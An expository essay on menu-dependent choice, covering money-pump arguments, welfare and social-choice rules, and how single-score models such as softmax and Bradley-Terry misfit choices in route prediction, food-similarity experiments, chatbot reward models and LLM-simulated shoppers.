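The main argument against menu-dependent choice is that it can cost a person money and get her nothing in return. Philosophers call a scheme that exploits this a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original offer to the associate professorship. He pays the dean $20 for each change and ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

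The candidate's preferences among pairs form a cycle, and Gustafsson's argument is about preferences of this kind. But the scheme can easily be adapted to someone who takes $6 over a good pen when those are the only options, and takes the good pen when a poor pen is also on offer. Suppose she starts with the $6.

| Step | What she can have | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The exploiter offers to swap her $6 for either pen | $6, good pen, poor pen | Good pen |
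| 2. He puts the poor pen away and offers $5.90 for the good one | Good pen, $5.90 | $5.90 |

If she had refused both offers, she would still have $6. She loses 10 cents because the exploiter removes the poor pen between the two trades. She prefers the good pen to the money when the poor pen is available, but prefers the money when it isn't. As long as she has enough cash, he can bring the poor pen back, sell her the good one for $6 again and buy it back for $5.90.

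The scheme assumes that she prefers the $6 to the good pen by enough that she would still choose slightly less than $6 over the pen. Gustafsson notes that the scheme doesn't require money and would work with any loss she cares about.

It also assumes that she doesn't see the second offer coming. If she did, she would realise that taking the pen leads to $5.90 and keep her $6. Gustafsson takes this objection seriously, because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. For cyclic preferences, he answers it by having the exploiter ask for payment at the start, and the same idea works here.

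The exploiter tells her in advance that he will offer her either of two pens for her $6 unless she pays him 10 cents to go away. She predicts that if she refuses to pay, she will see all three options and take the good pen. She is therefore choosing between $5.90 and the good pen. She prefers the money when those are the only two options, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the full $6 by refusing to pay and then refusing the pens.

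This version needs four assumptions, all of which Gustafsson states for his own argument:

- She knows the whole sequence of offers and predicts her later choices correctly.
- At each point, only the options she can still reach affect what it is rational to choose.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in any possible situation, however unlikely.

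Paying in advance is sensible, given what she will do later. Gustafsson objects to having preferences that make it sensible, not to the payment itself.

### Who can escape?

The argument has a gap when we apply it to menus. Once the exploiter has explained his plan, she knows about the poor pen. If knowing about it is enough to make the good pen more attractive than the money, she will refuse to pay, take the good pen later and lose nothing. The first scheme also fails if the poor pen still influences her after he has put it away. This is quite possible, since people's choices in the coupon experiment depended on prices they had seen earlier, and an out-of-stock battery affected which of the other batteries people chose.

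The diner and the dinner guest avoid exploitation for a similar reason. If the kitchen runs out of frog's legs, the diner still knows the kitchen is good, so he won't pay to go back to the salmon. If someone else takes the second apple after the guest has taken hers, she has no reason to return it, because she didn't take the last one. The exploiter can profit only from people whose reason for choosing an option disappears along with the extra option. This may or may not be true of people influenced by a decoy, and most experiments don't test it, because they don't remove the decoy after people have chosen.

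Gustafsson has two objections to the idea that she could simply decide at the start to keep her $6 and stick to the plan. If she still wants the good pen when it is in front of her, sticking to the plan means acting against her preference at that moment, which he considers irrational. If making the plan changes what she wants, she escapes only by giving up the preferences the argument is against. The second objection seems right, but the first is less convincing, because people often keep to a plan despite temptation, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to.

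The buyer could also deny that she is inconsistent, by treating a good pen beside a poor one and a good pen on its own as different things. Gustafsson allows such a distinction only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Gustafsson accepts that the man can care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward can count as a different outcome from staying at home otherwise. By the same standard, the guest can treat taking the last apple as different from taking one of two. But the buyer would have to explain why a worse pen nearby makes hers better. Although Gustafsson defends consistency and Sen doubts that it can be judged from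 choices alone, both have to decide which aims are reasonable before they can say whether someone's choices conflict.

The same issue has come up recently in statistics. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to fail to save one with the standard treatment, and so care about what would have happened under the other decision. Critics have argued that this leads to incoherent choices and money pumps. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk if the description of each outcome includes what would have happened otherwise. If we describe outcomes only by what actually happens and translate the preferences menu by menu, the preferences can become cyclic.

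The critics imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. Someone who values being saved by the safer game only half as much as being saved by the more dangerous one would choose the more dangerous game, which is absurd. But Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to set cash bail. About 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. If the two outcomes are independent for each defendant, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes a rearrest in 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the court to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably release people without bail. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, we can't use it to determine which choice is absurd.

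Even if being exploitable is a sign of irrationality, being safe from exploitation doesn't require a single ranking. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden show in *On Money Pumps* (2001) that behaviour can fail all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. For example, our buyer might let the menu influence her choices but refuse to pay for anything she already has or has turned down. She would still choose the $6 from the pair and the good pen from the three, but the exploiter would earn nothing from either scheme. Gustafsson would object that it is irrational to care about being exploited for its own sake. In his view, if the buyer is going to end up with the pen anyway, she has already lost the chance to keep her $6 for free, and she should pay if she prefers $5.90 to the pen.

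The exploitation argument is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of some decoy effects, but it doesn't show that everyone should follow a single ranking.

### What is good for someone whose choices conflict?

Economists usually judge how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose. This is difficult if someone would choose the $6 on one menu and the good pen on another. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for such cases: one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose that the buyer makes these choices:

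| Menu | She takes |
|---|---|
| $6, good pen | $6 |
| $6, poor pen | $6 |
| Good pen, poor pen | Good pen |
| $6, good pen, poor pen | Good pen |

She never takes the poor pen when she could have the $6 or the good pen, so the rule ranks both above it. But when the $6 and the good pen are both available, she takes each of them once, so the rule doesn't rank these two. An adviser who follows the rule can tell her not to take the poor pen, but not which of the other two to take.

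The rule never produces a cycle, however erratic her choices are. If $a$ ranked above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, she could not choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose something. But the rule may rank very few options. Each new menu can remove a comparison but not add one between options that have already appeared together. If she once picked the poor pen by mistake from the menu of three, the rule would no longer rank anything above it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. However, the $6 ranks above the good pen if the analyst discards her choice from the three because the decoy misled her, and below it if the analyst discards her choice from the pair because she hadn't looked properly at the good pen.

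A theory of how she chooses might settle which choices to trust, but different theories give different answers. As with the cameras, Masatlioglu and colleagues' theory of limited attention implies that she prefers the target (the good pen) to the decoy (the poor pen). Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it doesn't imply that she prefers the $6 to the poor pen, because she may like the poor pen more than the money but overlook it when those are the only two options.

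Consistent choices can mislead an adviser too. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who always chooses the option that makes her least happy, perhaps because she follows a bad rule of thumb. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank her options in exactly the wrong order. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists can't judge well-being from choices alone and must also make assumptions about what people want.

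Many economists try to work out what a person *truly* prefers, meaning what she would choose if she made no mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe good decisions as the ones people would make with full attention and information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. This definition works well for choices like picking a phone plan. Someone who wants the cheapest plan for 10 gigabytes a month has made a mistake if a decoy leads her to a more expensive one, and she could confirm the mistake with a calculator.

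This approach works less well when there is nothing to calculate. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued that it assumes there is a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose stable preferences our psychology distorts. In their example, someone with perfect information and reasoning is in a cafeteria. She might still feel more like having cake when it is at the front of the display than when it is at the back. She has made no error of reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal which dessert she truly prefers. The argument starts from the same view of desires as Sugden's earlier one.

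This objection is strong in the case of the pen. Even if the buyer knew everything about both pens and could think for as long as she liked, she might still want the good one more when it is next to the poor one. If so, there may be no fact about whether the pen or the $6 is better for her. But her choices might also settle with time, as they did in Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiment, so it would be premature to assume that she has no stable preference. Sugden's approach is to give people more opportunities without deciding which ones they ought to prefer. On that view, the shop does her no harm by stocking the poor pen, since she can still keep her $6.

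### Should society's choices depend on the menu?

A government that weighs the interests of many people faces a similar question, and here there is a formal case for menu dependence. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's famous proof that no method of combining people's preferences into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They use five conditions, most of them stronger than Arrow's:

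- *Rationality*: on each menu, society ranks options and lotteries over them by expected utility.
- *Strong Pareto*: if everyone likes one option at least as much as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does society.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds which preferences.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society ignores people's preferences about options that aren't on the menu.
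- *Menu independence*: removing an option from the menu doesn't change how society ranks the others.

No method satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag argue that the last two are the ones to question, and use Sen's apple against menu independence. They weaken it so that it covers only the removal of a *comparable* option, which means that each person likes some lottery over the remaining options exactly as much as the one removed. If there are enough possible options (at least $2n+4$ for $n$ people), only one method then satisfies the conditions. They call it *menu-contingent utilitarianism*. It rescales each person's utility so that her worst option on the menu counts as 0 and her best as 1, then adds up the results:

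$$W(x,M) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min_{y \in M} u_i(y)}{\max_{y \in M} u_i(y) - \min_{y \in M} u_i(y)}.$$

Anyone who is indifferent between all the options on the menu contributes zero.

This method can produce an attraction effect. Suppose a town with three residents chooses between a pool and a park, and a car park may also be on the menu.

| | Pool | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the first two residents | 10 | 8 | 0 |
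| Utility for the third resident | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Social total, pool and park only | 2 | 1 | |
| Social total, all three | 2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The pool wins against the park alone, but adding the car park makes the park win. The car park is a textbook decoy, because everyone prefers the park to it, but the third resident prefers it to the pool. The change has a rationale, though, because comparison with the car park shows that the first two residents like the park nearly as much as the pool. If they had given the car park a 9, it would have been comparable to the other two, and adding it would have changed nothing.

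A shopper could choose cameras the same way, with price and quality in place of the residents, by judging each difference against the range on the menu. But Peitler and Schlag assume that every individual has fixed preferences, so their theorem doesn't justify individuals' preferences changing with the menu. And a town that chooses this way can be exploited in the same kind of way as the buyer with the pens.

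Peitler and Schlag also show how to keep menu independence. If society is allowed to consider some of people's preferences about options that aren't on the menu, a similar set of conditions leads to a method that rescales each person's utility over everything that could be on offer. If each resident's best and worst possible options are among the three projects, the park wins under this method whether or not the car park is available.

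This second method has a major advantage when there are only two options, because menu-contingent utilitarianism then becomes a simple majority vote. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from David Pearce in which four of five children get 1,001 toys under the first plan and 1,000 under the second, but the fifth child dies under the first plan. Menu-contingent utilitarianism picks the first plan by four to one. The second method can take into account how much each of the four would mind dying compared with losing a toy, and it picks the second plan.

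## What goes wrong when one score per item is fitted to choices?

Many programs that predict people's choices ignore the rest of the menu. A shopping site or a route planner may give each item $x$ one score $s(x)$, fitted to past choices, and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

$$p(x,M) = \frac{e^{s(x)}}{\sum_{y \in M} e^{s(y)}}.$$

When the menu has only two items, this becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

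$$p(x,\{x,y\}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x)-s(y))}}.$$

Softmax is Luce's rule with weights $e^{s(x)}$, so a program that uses it assumes the constant-ratio rule. More data or a larger neural network can improve the scores, but no set of fixed scores can produce a similarity, attraction or compromise effect.

Near-copies cause the most obvious errors, as with the red and blue buses. A robot that works near people may need to predict which way someone will go round an obstacle, and there are usually many slightly different paths on each side. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path across a grid. With one good path on each side of the obstacle, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw two extra paths on the right, just as short as the first. Softmax treats the three right-hand paths as separate options and predicts that the left path's share will fall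 to 23%, but 41% of this group chose it.

Bobu and colleagues corrected the formula by dividing each path's weight by its similarity to the paths on offer, so that three near-copies together count about as much as one. Their version predicts that the left path keeps its 47.5%. The 37 people who saw the extra paths are enough to reject the softmax prediction but too few to distinguish 41% from 47.5%.

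### What comparisons of pairs can't show

Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. Messages A1 and A2 are nearly identical and of the first kind, and B is of the second. When people compare two messages at a time, A1 and A2 each beat B 60% of the time and tie with each other. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly with weights of 3, 3 and 2. But when all three messages are on offer, the same weights predict that 75% of people will choose A1 or A2, although only 60% like that kind of message.

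When every menu has only two items, the data can't show whether adding a third would change the choice between them. The choices can still contradict the Bradley-Terry model in other ways, for example if A is usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

The opposite error occurs if we fit the scores to choices from all three messages and use them to predict choices from pairs. A1 and A2 each get 30% of the choices and B gets 40%, so B has the highest score.

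| Scores fitted to | Weights of A1, A2 and B | Used to predict | B's predicted share | B's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 3, 3, 2 | All three | 25% | 40% |
| All three | 3, 3, 4 | A1 and B | 57% | 40% |

Splitting choices from the larger menu into pairs afterwards doesn't help. If someone picks B from the three messages, the dataset would record that B beat A1 and that B beat A2. Out of 100 people, 40 then count as choosing B over A1 and 30 as choosing A1 over B. The 30 who picked A2 add no comparison between A1 and B, so B again appears to win 57% of the time. Asking people to rank all three messages would avoid the error here, because the 60 people who like the first kind would put both A1 and A2 above B.

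### A test with pictures of food

*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) warns against cutting up menus in this way to collect judgements of similarity, though the practice is common. The experiments tested whether fixed scores fit these judgements. People saw a picture of a food and chose the most similar one from three or four others. If fixed scores fit, each option should have one score for its similarity to the first food.

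In one experiment, 207 people answered questions designed to produce menu effects. The clearest example offered a kiwi, a raspberry and one other fruit. People chose the kiwi more often when the third fruit was a strawberry, and the raspberry more often when it was a pear. The researchers explain this with Tversky's 1977 idea that a feature's influence depends on how common it is on the menu, but an ordinary similarity effect would produce the same choices.

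In the other experiment, the researchers drew four possible answers at random for each of 100 foods. They also made the four three-answer menus that each leave out one of those answers. About 30 people answered each question.

The researchers used two tests. The first finds the best-fitting scores and measures how far the observed answers are from the predicted ones. The second, a Bayesian version, simulates new answers from the fitted model and checks how often they differ from its predictions by as much as the observed answers do.

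| | Designed questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| p-value, classical test | 0.000015 | 0.00002 |
| p-value, Bayesian test | 0.041 | 0.0056 |
| Shift in scores between menus, relative to their spread | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last row comes from a model in which each item's score can vary randomly from menu to menu. Relative to the differences between items, the shifts were as large for random questions as for designed ones. The exact match is partly luck, because both estimates are quite uncertain. For the random questions, a typical shift changed the odds between two foods by about a third, whereas adding camera C roughly doubled the odds of B against A.

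Differences between people could also break the constant-ratio rule. To check for them, Corrêa and colleagues measured how unusual each person's answers were. After they removed one outlier, people varied no more than chance would explain. But this test would probably miss two groups of equal size, one judging by colour and the other by taste, because neither group's answers would be unusual. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one score per item fails even on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence that the menu changed anyone's judgement.

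### Learning the effects of the menu

A model can learn the menu's effects from data instead of assuming there are none. A 2019 model by Arjun Seshadri, Alex Peysakhovich and Johan Ugander estimates only the single-option effects described earlier, but a thousand items have almost a million of them. Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson's 2021 model avoids estimating each effect separately by calculating them from the items' features, such as price. Later neural networks can learn more complicated effects, but they usually don't separate the effects of single items from those of pairs or larger groups, so it is hard to see what they have learned.

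DeepHalo, the 2026 network from Zhang and colleagues, lets the researcher limit how many other items can jointly affect an item's score. It turns each item's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the menu, and uses the average to adjust each item's list. One round allows each other item to have its own effect, a second allows pairs to have joint effects, and so on. The network then turns the lists into scores and applies softmax.

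The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the options people chose, using choices held out for testing.

| Dataset | Number of choices | Plain softmax | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings at one hotel | 2,310 | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips, San Francisco area | 3,157 | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Trips to work, San Francisco area | 5,029 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Trips in London | 81,086 | 42.1% | 52.6% |
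| Hotel searches on Expedia | 275,609 | 7.2% | 8.0% |

DeepHalo did better every time, but menu effects don't account for all of the gain. On the last two datasets, a neural random utility model, which can't represent menu effects, already reached 50.5% and 7.6%. On the first three, a model with only single-item effects achieved most of the improvement.

Even the remaining gain doesn't prove that the menus changed anyone's preferences, because nobody assigned them at random. A commuter without a car has fewer ways to get to work, and probably different habits too, so the menu carries information about the person. This matters little for predicting choices in the same city, but a lot for predicting what would happen if the city added a bus line.

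Estimating unrestricted menu effects also takes a great deal of data. There are 15,504 ways to choose a menu of 15 from 20 items, and Zhang and colleagues used about 1.24 million simulated choices to test how well their network could represent arbitrary effects on such menus. Real choices may be simpler, since on the shopping trips a version limited to the joint effects of two other items fitted almost exactly as well as one with no limit.

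Setting the limit in advance also makes the results easier to interpret. In a simulation where at most two other items acted together, DeepHalo with the right limit typically gave the chosen option a probability of 91%. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary network and then removed all effects involving more than two other items, it gave the chosen option 47%. The ordinary network had spread simple effects over many complicated terms, so its simple terms meant little on their own.

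### Scores for chatbot answers

Developers of AI chatbots often train a *reward model* to score answers as people would, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward models still use the Bradley-Terry formula, and pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed in *RLHF and IIA* what can happen when menus get larger. They trained reward models on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also took the place of human judges, with instructions that made it choose an informative answer about 70% of the time.

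When each training menu had one answer of each kind, the reward model almost always gave the informative answers higher scores. When each menu had one short answer and three informative ones, it tended to prefer the short ones, and it predicted choices from new pairs less accurately than random guessing. The three informative answers had split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, while the short answer got 30%. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairs might help. But if the dataset records only that the chosen answer beat each of the others, the short answer still wins more of these comparisons than it loses, with 90 wins and 70 losses per 100 choices.

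They consider the problem minor when developers fit the scores to pairs and then train the chatbot to seek the highest score. The problem returns if a training method treats the chatbot's probability of writing an answer as that answer's score, because the menu then includes everything the chatbot could write. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings to one with 100. Fitting the pairs makes each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. The chatbot would then express the popular idea only 15/115, or 13%, of the time.

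Near-copies can distort the scores even when people compare only pairs and developers only want to know which answer is best. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, traced this to disagreement between the people who judge the answers. If people compare every pair equally often, the usual method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose answer $a$ beats $b$ with 60% of the choices and beats $c$ with 55%, while $b$ beats $c$ with 70%. We then add a near-copy of $c$ to the dataset:

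| Answer | Average win rate | With a near-copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| $b$ | 55.0% | 60.0% |

Answer $b$ now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about any pair. The ranking changed because these preferences don't fit on a single scale, so the fitted scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. This dependence comes from the fitting and is not a context effect in people.

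Procaccia and colleagues reduce the weight of answers that have many close neighbours, much as Bobu and colleagues did with paths. If each copy of $c$ counts half, $a$ ranks first again. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this method is stable as long as people's choices change smoothly with the content of the answers. Developers still need a good measure of how similar two answers are.

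In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the trained program nearly always chose the majority's favourite of two options. When the researchers added a third option, it nearly always chose the other of the original two. The paper calls this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is the sense used for voting rules, because the simulated voters' own preferences between the original two options stayed the same.

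Better scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, because choices between two answers don't contain enough information about how judges disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that these choices alone can't reveal the mix of preferences among different types of judges. To learn that mix, researchers need rankings of at least three answers.

### Simulated shoppers

A language model reads the whole menu before it answers, so it can show context effects that fixed scores rule out. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a model shows the same effects as people. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to respond as that person would. In one study, 501 people and their simulated copies made hypothetical choices among printers, televisions and phone plans. The researchers wrote new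 questions so that the model couldn't have seen the answers in its training data.

| | People | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | Significant | None detected |
| Compromise effect | None detected | Significantly reversed |

The paper presents this as a sign that the copies are too rational. That is a fair reading of the attraction result, but not of the compromise result, because people didn't show the compromise effect on average either, and only those who took longer to answer did. Even without a decoy, the copies also chose the target far more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase the target's share.

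The copies matched the individual's own choice 58% of the time for pairs, where random guessing would give 50%, and 55% to 59% of the time for menus of three, where it would give 33%. So they reflected something about people's tastes but not how a decoy changes their choices. A company that used them to decide which products to put side by side could easily be misled.

### When one score is enough

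*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry score as a local approximation that sums up whatever mattered to people among the items they compared. Any single score can sensibly be treated this way. Errors from changing the menu rarely arise if future menus have the same size and a similar mix of items. For example, weights of 3 and 2 correctly predict every choice between one message of each kind, even though they do badly when there are two of one kind.

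One score also works better when the items are about equally different from each other, or when a program only needs to find the best item and one is well ahead. A shift that changes the odds by a third matters when two foods are almost equally similar to another food, but not when one of them gets nearly all the choices. With little data, a few well-estimated scores may predict better than thousands of uncertain estimates of menu effects.

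Before using scores fitted to choices between pairs to predict choices from larger menus, a researcher can collect some choices from menus of three or four items, including a few near-copies and dominated items, and check whether the odds of choosing one item over another change from menu to menu. If the odds hardly change, one score per item is probably good enough for menus of that kind.
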